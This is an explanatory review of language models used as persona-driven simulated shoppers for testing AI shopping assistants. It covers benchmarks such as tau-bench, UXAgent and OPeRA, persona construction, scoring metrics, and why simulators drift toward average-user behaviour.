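# Language models with personas as simulated users for testing AI shopping agents, and the problem of average-user behaviour

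## What is a simulated shopper, and what is it used to test?

A simulated shopper is a language model that plays the part of a customer, so that developers can test a shop's software without recruiting real customers. Increasingly, the software being tested is also a language model, such as an assistant that answers questions and recommends products in conversation. Amazon's Rufus is one of the most widely deployed of these assistants. Developers use simulated shoppers to score such assistants, try out page designs and train recommendation systems. How well the results apply to real customers depends partly on whether a model told to be a particular shopper behaves like that shopper or like shoppers in general.

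*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu et al., 2025) describes a test of this kind on Rufus. Its example prompt gives the model the persona of a 34-year-old professional who wants a monitor for a home office, prefers eco-friendly products under $400, and cares about display quality and customer reviews. The model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then works in a web browser. At each step it receives the goal, the history so far and a simplified text version of the page, and it outputs one action from a short list that includes clicking, typing and going back. It types a question to Rufus, gets a reply, may click on a recommended product, and continues until it ends the session. It then fills in a survey, and its ratings of Rufus from 1 to 5 on matters such as usability, trust and mental effort are used as the assistant's score.

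This test involves two AI systems. Rufus is the *shopping agent*, an AI system that helps a person shop or shops for them. Claude is the *simulated user*, or simulated shopper, which stands in for the person. The description in the prompt is a *persona*. It can include age, income, habits and preferences, and in some systems it is a learned code instead of text. Sun and colleagues wrote one persona for each of 40 real people who had done the same shopping tasks, so their simulated users are *digital twins*, each a copy of an identified person.

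If the simulated user forgets its budget or misreads the page, the shopping agent gets a worse rating for a failure it didn't cause.

Other simulated shoppers never talk to an agent. With *UXAgent* (2025), the open-source system on which Sun and colleagues ran their twins, a researcher can generate thousands of personas and send a model through a website with each one. The researcher then watches recordings of the visits or interviews the simulated users to find flaws in a planned usability study before any real participant takes part. *SimGym* (2026) applies the idea to testing pages. In an ordinary A/B test, a shop shows two versions of a page to different groups of visitors and compares what they do. With *SimGym*, simulated shoppers visit both versions, and the developer uses the difference in their behaviour to predict what the real test would find.

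A simulator can also predict behaviour that a shop has already recorded. In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 64,729 sessions from 11,010 users of a large Asian shopping platform and measured how well various simulators reproduced them. This tests only the simulator, but the purpose is to find one that could replace customers when a shop evaluates or trains the algorithm that chooses which products to show.

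Simulated users are older than language models. In the 2000s, researchers used rule-based and statistical ones to tune dialogue systems (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*). For recommendation, RecoGym (2018) and RecSim (2019) let researchers control a simulated user's behaviour by setting parameters, while Virtual-Taobao (2019) learned customers' behaviour from a marketplace's logs. These programs could click and buy, but they couldn't hold the open-ended conversation needed to test an assistant like Rufus.

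### How τ-bench works

Much of the later evidence about simulated customers comes from one benchmark, *τ-bench*, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The retail tasks mostly concern what happens after a purchase (cancelling, returning, exchanging, changing an address), so they test customer service and provide little evidence about how people choose products.

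Each task has a user model, an agent and a database of the shop's records. The user model, originally GPT-4, receives a written instruction describing who the customer is and what they want. The agent receives a policy document and a set of tools, which are functions that read or change the database. The agent never sees the customer's instruction, and the user model never sees the agent's tool calls. They share only the conversation, which runs until the user model outputs a stop signal.

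In one retail task, the simulated shopper is instructed to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Shop policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The instruction specifies that if only one is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves more money but wants to know both amounts. It also describes Davis as in debt, sad and very brief. A successful agent looks up the order, works out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, reports both figures, and processes the return.

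A program then checks that the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and that the agent's messages contain the required figures. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. Scoring is fast and consistent because nobody has to judge the conversation. However, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still pass if it breaks the policy by processing the return without asking for confirmation.

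This scoring works only if every task has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote each instruction until no ambiguity remained, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to look for problems. As a result, the instruction fixes in advance nearly everything about the customer that could change the outcome, which makes a τ-bench user more like a scripted actor than a randomly sampled customer. Davis's sadness, for example, can affect the wording of the messages but should not affect what counts as success.

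The same limit applies to the benchmark's measure of reliability, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. The benchmark averages this over tasks. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 54%, and a pass^8 of zero. In 2024 GPT-4o scored about 61% on retail tasks for one attempt and about 25% for eight. In Sierra's *τ-Bench* announcement, the company described the second figure as the chance of resolving the same issue for eight different customers. That is generous. The eight trials use one instruction and one user model, and only the random sampling of words differs between them, so the figure measures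 reliability with one customer who phrases things eight ways.

Agents have improved a great deal since then. By March 2026, text agents that reason before replying reached about 85%, according to Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement. At that level, faults in the test start to matter as much as faults in the agent. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard lists known grading or specification problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, though Sierra has since corrected many tasks. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor, also reports mistakes by the simulated user. A manual review found them in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline ones, and they were serious enough to prevent the agent from completing the task in 12% and 13% of conversations respectively. These rates of serious error are about as large as the share of tasks that the best agents still fail, but they come from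 an older user model, so they can't be subtracted from today's scores.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) also found that agents' success rates on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the user model. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, 451 people took the user model's place. Even so, the use of simulated users is still spreading. In Sierra's *Hyper-τ-bench*, an AI system has to build a customer-service agent from a company's records, and the finished agent is tested with simulated customers.

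### Why developers simulate customers

Developers mainly complain that human testing is slow. Sun and colleagues point out that companies can change an AI assistant weekly or even daily, while a conventional user study takes weeks to plan, recruit for and analyse. By the time the results arrive, the company may have replaced the version that people tested.

Simulated shoppers also cost less than human participants. Yao and colleagues put the cost of one task at $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the user model. Sun and colleagues paid their human participants $15.50 an hour for sessions that averaged 37.5 minutes, or a little under $10 per person for two shopping tasks, excluding staff time. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but the gap is wide enough to change how often a company can afford to test.

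Simulated shoppers also make tests repeatable, whereas a real customer who repeats a conversation remembers the first one. With DAPLab's *VISTA*, a simulation toolkit from Columbia University, researchers can repeat a scenario and compare agents on it without a human evaluator for every run. Sierra's *Simulations*, a description of the company's commercial testing product, centres its argument on repeatability. Developers can test conventional software once and ship it because the same input gives the same output, but an AI agent may answer the same question differently each time. Sierra therefore generates mock customers who vary in language, tone and comfort with technology, runs them against the agent many times, and has a third model judge the conversations. Developers can block a release when the agent fails, "just like unit tests", the small automatic checks that programmers run after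 every change. Sierra's clients run more than 35,000 such tests a day.

Simulated shoppers also let a shop test a page or an assistant before release. A shop that tests a bad page or a faulty assistant on real buyers loses sales during the test. *SimGym* avoids this loss by using simulated buyers instead.

These are good reasons, but they do not all need the same kind of simulator. Someone checking whether a change broke the returns process needs a simulated customer who asks for a return the same way each time, and that customer hardly needs to resemble a real one. Predicting whether shoppers will like the assistant requires simulated customers who resemble real shoppers much more closely. Sierra, which sells the product, also credits simulation with resolution rates of up to 90% for its clients, but it gives no figure for similar agents tested in other ways.

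### What makes a simulated shopper valid

A test with simulated shoppers is valid if the conclusion a developer draws from it also holds for real customers. A simulator can be "realistic" in three senses. *Individual fidelity* is how closely it matches one particular person. *Population fidelity* is how closely a set of simulated users matches the spread of behaviour among real ones. The third sense is whether the simulator leads to correct conclusions about the agent, such as which of two agents is better or how often an agent succeeds. For success rates, researchers use the *calibration error*, which is the gap between an agent's success rate with simulated users and its success rate with people, averaged over groups of tasks of similar difficulty.

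A simulator can have one of these without the others. For example, suppose 100 people want a monitor. Seventy will buy the cheapest one that works, and thirty will pay more for a sharper screen. Agent A always recommends the cheapest, so it satisfies 70 of them. Agent B first asks what matters most and then recommends accordingly, but one in ten shoppers in each group leaves because of the extra question, so it satisfies 90.

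One simulator, the "typical shopper", ignores the personas and plays everyone as a bargain hunter. Another, the "shuffled" simulator, plays 70 bargain hunters and 30 people who want a sharp screen, but assigns the roles at random. It gets a randomly chosen person right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

| | Individuals matched | Want a sharper screen | Satisfied by agent A | Satisfied by agent B |
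|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real shoppers | – | 30 | 70 | 90 |
| Typical shopper | 70 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Shuffled | 58 (on average) | 30 | 70 | 90 |

How closely a simulator must match real shoppers, and in what respects, depends on what the developer wants to find out. The typical-shopper simulator matches individuals better than the shuffled one, but it ranks the wrong agent higher. The shuffled simulator gets the comparison exactly right, even though it is wrong about 42 people in 100. The typical-shopper simulator has no variety, but it would still show that agent A is better than a broken copy of itself that crashes in half of all conversations.

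The typical-shopper simulator is an extreme case of *average-user behaviour*, a simulator's tendency to act like a typical shopper regardless of whom it is meant to represent. One way to look for it is a *persona-shuffle test*, which gives the simulator another person's persona and checks whether its predictions get worse. If they do not, the original persona was not making them more accurate.

Zhao and colleagues test simulators in two modes, and the results can diverge. In *replay*, the simulator sees each step of a recorded session and predicts what the shopper did next. The next step always comes from the recording, even if the prediction was wrong. The simulator's *next-action accuracy* is the share of steps at which it predicts exactly the right action. In *rollout*, the simulator acts freely and its own actions determine what it sees next, so small errors can add up. Because a rollout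 soon leaves the real shopper's path, it has to be compared with real sessions on overall patterns, such as how long sessions last and how they end.

A simulator can predict shoppers' next actions more accurately than another and still do no better on other tests. In replay of single sessions, the simulator Customer-R1 had a next-action accuracy of 31%, against 12% for Agent4Rec, which used the same underlying language model. In rollout, both scored 0.74 for population fidelity, where higher is better. A third simulator, STA, had a next-action accuracy of 29%, slightly below Customer-R1's. But when Zhao and colleagues tested STA and Customer-R1 on a change to the recommendation algorithm that the platform had already tried on real customers, STA reproduced 30% of the real effect on clicks and Customer-R1 only 19%.

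Developers use next-action accuracy to train simulators as well as to evaluate them. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they train a model further to reproduce recorded sessions from real shoppers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model chooses its own action and receives a reward when that action meets a criterion, usually matching what the real shopper did. Zhao and colleagues object that rewarding only exact matches treats a plausible alternative as no better than an invalid action. The monitor example suggests a further problem. If a model cannot tell from the persona which kind of shopper it is playing, it gets the most reward by always choosing the most common action. This matches the real shopper's action 70 times in 100, compared with 58 for a simulator that produces the right mix of actions.

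## How is a persona turned into a shopper that can use a website?

Software has to turn a persona, which is only text, into the clicks and typing that a website responds to. *UXAgent*, the system Sun and colleagues used to run their digital twins, does this, and it is a useful example because its developers published the prompts. The "agents" in *UXAgent* are simulated users, not shopping agents.

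A researcher starts by writing one example persona and choosing a mix of ages, genders and incomes. For each new persona, a program draws an age, gender and income from this mix and asks a language model to write the rest in the format of an example. The program picks a random earlier persona as the example each time, to avoid near-copies. The published sample is Michael, a 42-year-old marketing manager in San Francisco who earns $75,000, researches products thoroughly, ignores trends and likes neutral colours. His goal, given on a separate line, is to buy a large inflatable spider for Halloween.

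A web page's HTML, the code a browser uses to draw it, is full of layout instructions. *UXAgent* removes the styling and scripts, keeps the visible text, links, buttons and form fields, and gives every button or field a unique name such as "product.add_to_cart". It also adds labels where the text alone would be unclear, so "4.2" becomes "Rating: 4.2 out of 5 stars".

In *UXAgent*, the model can click, type, type and submit, clear a field, go back or end the session. It can't scroll, so a patient shopper who studies the whole list can leave the same record as an impatient one who glances at the top. *OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 51 Amazon customers over four weeks, and scrolls made up 66.5% of all their actions.

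### One shopper, one jacket

In one published session, the simulated shopper is looking for work, worries about money and wants a navy jacket for networking meetings. Two loops control the shopper at the same time. In the fast loop, one prompt turns the page into a list of observations, another updates a plan and marks the next step, and a third converts that step into an action. In the slow loop, the model generates reflections on recent events. It also generates stray thoughts, because people's minds wander while they shop.

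The shopper types "woman's jacket" and submits the search. While the results come in, the slow loop adds a worry about affording essentials and a note to look for the cheapest suitable option. The shopper then clicks on a hooded, fleece-lined parka, selects navy, selects medium and adds it to the cart, ending the trace after five actions.

Every observation, plan, action and thought goes into a memory as a dated sentence. The memory soon grows long, so the program retrieves the entries with the highest scores:

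score = (*w*₁ × importance + *w*₂ × relevance + *w*₃ × recency) × *w*₄

Importance is a model's rating of how closely an entry relates to the shopper's goal. Relevance is how similar the entry's meaning is to the current situation. The recency score falls exponentially with the entry's age, to 37% after one unit of time and below 1% after five. The first three weights differ between the loops, with the fast loop giving more weight to recent entries and the slow loop to relevant ones. The last weight depends on the type of entry.

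The persona is more evident in the shopper's thoughts in this session than in its actions, which could be almost anyone's. Despite the note about price, the shopper opened one product and used no filter or sorting. It may have compared prices on the results page, but the action record doesn't show this. Even the search term is generic, like the planning prompt's example of a correct search, "woman's jacket". Under the same prompt, every persona must keep searches short, leave out size and colour, and never return to a rejected product. These rules are probably there to stop the simulator from getting stuck, but they also give every persona the same shopping habits.

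After the session, the researcher can load the persona and its memory into a chat window and ask the simulated shopper why it did something, have it fill in a usability questionnaire, or show it a mock-up of a new design. The model writes its answers from the saved text, so they can be fully consistent with the session and still be poor evidence of how a person would have felt.

### What the jacket study tested

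The *UXAgent* case study used 60 generated personas, spread evenly across three genders and five income brackets, all with the goal "buy a jacket". The shop was part of WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing web agents. Forty-five personas bought something, and average spending was $57.50. Sessions averaged 9.26 steps at about eight seconds each, or a little over a minute.

Five user-experience researchers, with between one and six years in the field, then spent about 40 minutes each examining the results as if the study were their own. On a five-point scale, they rated the data 3.4 for helpfulness, 3.6 for trustworthiness and 3.0 for realism. They liked the interview tool best, rating it 4.8. One researcher noticed that the study counted actions without separating them by type, the kind of flaw the system is meant to expose. The researchers also found the logs of the model's thoughts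 hard to read. *UXCascade* (Holter, Koh and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a tool that groups such logs by persona trait, goal and outcome.

*UXAgent* acknowledges that nobody compared the 60 sessions with those of real shoppers, so the realism score is an opinion. The 75% purchase rate is also weak evidence of how customers behave, since every simulated shopper was instructed to buy.

One finding shows why the missing comparison matters. Most of the researchers noticed that non-binary personas bought less often. One suspected that the shop stocked few unisex jackets, and found a session in which a non-binary shopper searched for "unisex jacket", opened a women's jacket and left without buying anything. *UXAgent* treats this session as proof of the explanation, but one session can't prove it, and a model with a stereotyped idea of non-binary shoppers could produce the same trace.

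### Where personas come from

*UXAgent* generates its personas to match population statistics. This takes few resources and gets the proportions right for whatever attributes the researcher specifies. But *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) explains that when personas are built from census data, each individual is fictitious and only the totals are real. *UXAgent*'s personas therefore can't be checked for how closely they match particular people.

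The model also has to invent everything the statistics leave out. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects simulated opinions in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*. They started with personas that had only census attributes such as age, sex, race and state. They then had models add education and occupation, then tastes and political views, and in the last version write a free description. Across roughly a million personas from six models, simulated opinions became more skewed as the share of model-written text grew. In one simulation of the 2024 US presidential election, every state voted Democratic when the personas had the most model-written text.

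The skew also affected consumer choices. Personas with more invented detail more often preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one that was not environmentally friendly. Li and colleagues had no answers from real people to the car question, so they could show that these choices drifted from those of the census-only personas, but not that they were less accurate. A shop that tested a premium green product on such personas could still easily overestimate demand. *MetaPersona* (2026) concludes more generally that careful prompting can't make up for personas that misrepresent the population.

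Personas can be built from surveys and interviews with real people. Wang and colleagues asked the Amazon customers in their study about demographics, shopping habits, trust in advertising, use of reviews and personality, and offered them a 20-minute interview. A persona made this way can include details that logs don't record, such as a budget or the reason someone avoids a brand, but it is limited to what people notice about themselves and are willing to report. Collecting detailed answers also takes time. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) points out that the best-known success with interview-based personas, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, relied on two-hour interviews.

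Shopping histories are a cheaper source of information about real people, because shops already hold them. In *PAARS* (Mansour, Perelli and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a customer's searches, views and purchases and writes a profile from them. The history shows what the customer did, including habits they might not mention in an interview. But the model guesses the customer's age range, marital status and income, so it might well describe someone who shops for an elderly parent as elderly.

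The fourth source uses no written description. *SimPersona* (Foumani, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) summarises each buyer's clicks in one shop as 403 numbers: 16 on visits, browsing and spending, 384 on the products viewed, carted and bought, and three that mark which product data exist. A trained network then assigns the buyer one of a fixed set of codes. The codes record how each type of buyer behaves and how common that type is, but not why they behave that way, and the model treats two people with the same code as the same shopper.

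### Choices that narrow behaviour in advance

Even a well-sourced persona has to be written into a prompt. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 earlier papers and identified nine common ways to give a model a demographic identity, which combine three formats with three ways of indicating the group. The prompt can address the model directly ("You are..."), ask it to think of someone else, or present the details as an interviewer's questions and a person's answers. It can state the group in a phrase, list it in labelled fields, or only hint at it with a name such as "Ms. Garcia". The researchers had five models write self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity, and answer 100 survey questions for eight of those combinations.

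Names and the interview format reduced stereotyped vocabulary in all five models, and in most of them made the self-descriptions within a group more varied. When an English prompt asked the model OLMo-2-32B to think of an identity such as "a Hispanic woman", it wrote nearly 99% of the self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in another language. It wrote none in another language when given the same identity in interview format.

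The survey answers depended less on wording. When the prompt stated the group explicitly, the interview format reduced the distance between the best model's answers and real people's from 0.14 to 0.12, compared with 0.25 for random answers. None of these tasks involved shopping, but the results are a good reason for developers to try several wordings before trusting one. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports that switching among three wordings of the same demographic information changed a simulator's score by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the experiment.

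A stated trait can also affect unrelated choices. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed only a simulated user's appetite for risk and found that its choice of phone-case colour could change too. Telling the model that the user had no colour preference often failed to stop this. Across five models, unrelated choices such as colour still shifted in 38% to 76% of 477 test cases. Stating a definite preference, such as one for muted finishes, cut the figure to under 4%.

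When a persona leaves out a preference, the model fills it in by association, so cautious shoppers may all end up with grey phone cases. The persona's writer can prevent this by specifying every preference, but then the writer has made the choice that the simulation was supposed to predict.

Developers sometimes hope to restore variety with the *sampling temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's output. If the model gives option *i* a probability *pᵢ*, then at temperature *T* it picks that option with probability

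*pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*).

At a temperature of 1, a language model samples from its own probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely option. Mansour and colleagues use 0 by default. Suppose a model with a given persona is 70% likely to buy a cheap monitor and 30% likely to buy a sharper one. At 0, every simulated shopper with that persona buys the cheap one, so any variety has to come from differences between personas.

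A higher temperature helps only if the model already spreads probability across several answers. Lutz and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B gave a single survey answer a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases. It was good at finding the majority's answer but reproduced the spread around it poorly. If two options have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 at a temperature of 1, doubling the temperature still produces the likelier option 97% of the time.

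Where models are less certain, more randomness can bring the spread of their answers closer to people's, as *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found in a rerun of an experiment on business decisions. But more randomness also produces more invalid answers, according to *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026). The extra variety doesn't come from differences between personas either, so the same persona may buy the cheap monitor in one run and the sharp one in the next.

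A goal that includes the outcome can also leave the persona with little effect on what the shopper does. Foumani and colleagues found that when the goal contained "buy" or "browse", their model learned to rely on that word and could ignore the persona code. They therefore began training with neutral goals such as "You are interested in skirts", so the model had to learn from the code which shoppers buy and which only look. Giving different personas the same goal can still be useful. *PACEShop* (2026), a benchmark for shopping assistants, pairs each shopping query with four personas so that differences in the right answer must come from the shopper.

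*UXAgent* and the simulated shop of Mansour and colleagues leave out images. A simulated shopper who would choose a jacket by its looks has only a title, a price, a rating and some descriptive text to go on, which probably pushes every persona towards choosing products by their specifications. *See, Think, Act* (Zhang, Gesi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much screenshots help a model predict what the shoppers in *OPeRA* did next. A small model trained on those shoppers' sessions reached a next-action accuracy of 44.57% with text and screenshots, against 38.44% with text alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted without that training, reached 9.46% with screenshots and 7.66% without.

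## How well do language models predict a real shopper's next action?

Researchers measure next-action accuracy in replay, where a language model predicts each step of a recorded session. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, write the task as a function:

*f*(*c*₁…*c*ₜ, *a*₁…*a*ₜ₋₁, *r*₁…*r*ₜ₋₁) = (*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *c* stands for the pages the shopper has seen (including the current one), *a* for the shopper's earlier actions, and *r* for the reasons behind them. At step *t*, the model outputs a reason and then an action. Wang and colleagues also include the shopper's persona in the inputs.

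### How a prediction is scored

Most of these studies score predictions by exact match. A predicted click counts as correct only if the model names the right button or link, and a predicted search only if it uses the right words. A prediction that the shopper will leave the site only has to get the action right.

Suppose a shopper clicks eight times, searches once and then leaves. A program predicts a click at all ten steps and happens to pick the right button twice. Its exact-match accuracy is 20%, but its accuracy is 80% if only the type of action counts.

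The F1 score is a stricter way to grade action types. It combines precision (the share of the program's "click" answers that were really clicks) with recall (the share of real clicks that it caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For clicks, the lazy program has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.89. For searching and leaving, its F1 is zero. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, about 0.30. Weighted F1 gives common actions more weight and comes to 0.71. A session-outcome score covers only the last step, where the model predicts whether the shopper buys or leaves.

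In the benchmark version of *OPeRA*, 86.3% of actions are clicks. On its test set, a program that always answered "click" would have a weighted F1 of about 81% and a macro-F1 of about 31%. Exact match is much harder to inflate this way because the program would also have to name the button. Its weakness is actions without details, such as leaving or scrolling, for which a one-word answer gets full marks.

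### Prompting and fine-tuning

Lu and colleagues used 31,865 Amazon sessions from 3,526 customers who had opted into a beta test and agreed to data collection. Each session begins with a search and ends with either a purchase (4,432 sessions) or the shopper leaving (27,433). Of the 17 prompted models in the main comparison, DeepSeek-R1 predicted the shopper's next action most accurately, at 11.86%. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close at 11.69%.

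Fine-tuning helped more than choosing a bigger model. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 4.25% with prompting alone to 16.67% after training on real sessions, and to 17.26% when the training data also included a written reason for each action. The logs don't record these reasons, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them, using recordings of real customers thinking aloud as examples.

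The reasons added little to Qwen's accuracy but raised its F1 for predicting purchases from 27% to 34%. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, they raised accuracy from 9.31% to 15.77%. Lu and colleagues present the reasons only as text that helps a model predict actions, not as the shoppers' real thoughts.

The prompted models tended to keep their first search term, filter heavily and buy too often, whereas real shoppers searched 2.82 times per session on average and rarely used filters. When one customer searched for "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling, the fine-tuned Qwen predicted the correction, but Claude predicted a click on a product. Lu and colleagues suspect that developers have optimised these models to complete tasks, which would make them poor at simulating shoppers who give up.

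A score of 11.86% means little without a comparison to simple rules. A program that answered "leave" at every step after the first would be right at about 14% of those steps across the whole dataset. If the test sessions have a similar mix, that program would beat every prompted model tested. Always predicting a purchase at the last step would give an F1 of about 24%, against DeepSeek-R1's 20%. Neither rule would be useful as a simulated shopper.

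### Shoppers with known personas

The logs used by Lu and colleagues contain no personas. To build *OPeRA*, Wang and colleagues recruited 84 frequent Amazon customers by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. The participants installed a browser extension and shopped normally for four weeks. Fifty-one produced at least one usable session, for a total of 692 sessions and 28,904 actions.

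After certain actions, the extension had an 8% chance of opening a pop-up that asked why the shopper had taken that action. It collected 604 answers. The personas came from surveys and optional interviews. The extension did not record checkout pages, so a "purchase" in *OPeRA* is a click on a button such as "buy now" or "proceed to checkout".

For the benchmark, the researchers removed scrolling, page changes and sessions with fewer than five actions, which left 527 sessions and 5,856 actions. They also removed every action involving Rufus, so the benchmark contains no evidence about how people use a shopping agent.

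Wang and colleagues tested four prompted models on 902 steps from 15 of the shoppers, with and without the persona. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Exact match: persona / none | Action type, macro-F1: persona / none | Session outcome, weighted F1: persona / none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.51 / 22.06 | 48.78 / 45.55 | 47.54 / 58.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.75 / 15.52 | 27.37 / 27.43 | 46.36 / 48.86 |
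| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.75 / 10.75 | 31.58 / 25.33 | 43.52 / 43.10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.31 / 8.31 | 24.29 / 23.69 | 36.64 / 33.21 |

The persona didn't improve exact match for any model. GPT-4.1 made five fewer correct predictions out of 902, a difference best treated as no effect. GPT-4.1's outcome score fell by 11 points, but that score depends on only 90 final steps. The persona did help all four models predict the kind of click, such as opening a review or choosing a size. Claude's weighted F1 rose from 22.76% to 27.27%, and the other models gained between 1 and 1.4 points.

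Wang and colleagues conclude that a persona gives a model useful expectations about behaviour but may add noise when the model has to choose a specific action. Most steps in a session may also depend very little on who the shopper is. Between 61% and 76% of all predictions were clicks on the wrong button. About a fifth of real clicks in the benchmark involved reviews, and a persona describing a shopper as a keen reader of reviews doesn't reveal which review they will open.

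The shoppers in the sample may also have been too similar for personas to improve predictions much. *Customer-Agent* (2026) criticises *OPeRA* because its users have similar incomes and shopping habits, which is a common risk when participants recruit their friends.

Training on real behaviour made a much larger difference. When Lu and colleagues repeated their experiment on *OPeRA*, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, with no persona in its input, reached 32.04%, or 35.14% with written reasons.

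### Rewarding the right action

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shop-R1*, followed supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using a reward designed to stop the model from scoring easy points by always leaving. The model gets 0.5 for a valid output format and 0.3 for the right type of action. A click gets another 0.2 for naming any button, plus up to 1,000 if the name is close enough to the right one, with closer matches scoring higher. Searches are scored in much the same way. A correct exit is therefore worth 0.8 and a perfect click about 1,001. The model also gets a small bonus for confidence in its written reason, measured by how far its word probabilities are from uniform, so a confident but false reason still gets the bonus.

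With this reward, a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached 27.72%, compared with 16.76% after supervised fine-tuning alone. *Shop-R1* presents this as a relative improvement of over 65%. The breakdown by action is less impressive:

| Real action | Supervised fine-tuning | With the *Shop-R1* reward |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 4.93% | 7.39% |
| Search | 3.84% | 7.53% |
| Leave | 49.80% | 81.84% |

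About four-fifths of the extra correct predictions were exits. The test set has 1,879 actions, of which 512 are exits, so always predicting an exit would score 27.2%, half a percentage point below the headline result of 27.72%. A model one-sixth the size matched that result, and *Shop-R1* acknowledges that the smaller model did so almost entirely by predicting exits.

The researchers also ran an ablation, switching off one part of the method at a time. Without the extra reward for difficult actions, the model mostly left the site, and its F1 for action types fell from 31% to 12%. Its exact-match accuracy, however, rose very slightly, to 27.83%. The reward made the simulator's behaviour more varied, but exact-match accuracy did not reflect that improvement.

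Scrolling causes a similar problem in *See, Think, Act*, where Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of reward to a model that also saw screenshots. They put scrolling back into *OPeRA* and merged each run of scrolls into one action with no direction or distance. Of the 1,508 test actions, 545 were scrolls, so always answering "scroll" would score 36.1%. The text-only model scored 38.44%, which is barely better, while the model with screenshots scored a more convincing 44.57%. Neither model ever predicted typing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted clicks at about 97% of steps and almost never predicted scrolls, which explains much of its very low score.

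Scores from these studies can't be ranked together because the easy answers differ so much between test sets. The last column is calculated from each study's action counts.

| Simulator | Exact match | Best score from one fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted (Lu and colleagues) | 11.86% | about 14% ("leave") |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with reasons (Lu and colleagues) | 17.26% | about 14% ("leave") |
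| Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning (*Shop-R1*) | 27.72% | 27.2% ("leave") |
| GPT-4.1, prompted without a persona (Wang and colleagues) | 22.06% | 4.4% ("leave") |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B with screenshots (*See, Think, Act*) | 44.57% | 36.1% ("scroll") |

By this comparison, GPT-4.1's 22% is the strongest of the five results, even though two of the others are higher. The methods of averaging accuracy also differ. Lu and colleagues calculate it for each session and then average the sessions, so a short visit counts as much as a long one, while Wang and colleagues pool all the steps.

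### Results from 2026

Stronger general models are not automatically better at this task. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 985 steps from *OPeRA*. Without a persona, its accuracy was 19.09%, about twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but no better than GPT-4.1's a year earlier on a very similar test. Adding the real persona again didn't help, and accuracy fell to 17.06%. The model's weighted F1 for action types was between 78% and 84%, close to what always predicting "click" would score.

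Accuracy was much higher, at 25.69%, with a different kind of persona. To build it, Chen and colleagues had the model go through a shopper's recorded actions, compare each choice with the alternatives on the page, and infer what the shopper believed and valued. They caution that some of the gain may come from the format, since a persona built from shopping episodes resembles the prediction task more than a list of traits does.

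Possible leakage is a more serious concern. The personas may have contained hints about the answers if they drew on the sessions used to test next-action prediction. For a separate test on product categories, Chen and colleagues built personas from 70% of each shopper's sessions and tested them on the rest, but they describe no such split for next actions.

*ShopMind* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest *OPeRA* score among these 2026 studies, 41.22%. Its simulator, which runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, keeps a written record of what the shopper believes, is unsure about and intends to do. At each step it proposes four actions and simulates two steps ahead for each. It then chooses among them using the persona, the record and a "critic", a small model trained to tell real shoppers' actions from alternatives. The score was 37.10% when steps that ended a session were left out, so easily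 predicted exits can't explain the result.

The same experiment shows that accuracy alone can be misleading, because a simulator with higher accuracy can be worse at predicting purchases. A simple prompted baseline scored only 6.10% on exact match but had an F1 of 67% for purchases, compared with 54% for *ShopMind*. In the researchers' rerun of *Customer-R1* (2025), a simulator developed on *OPeRA*, accuracy was 27.82% and the F1 for purchases was zero.

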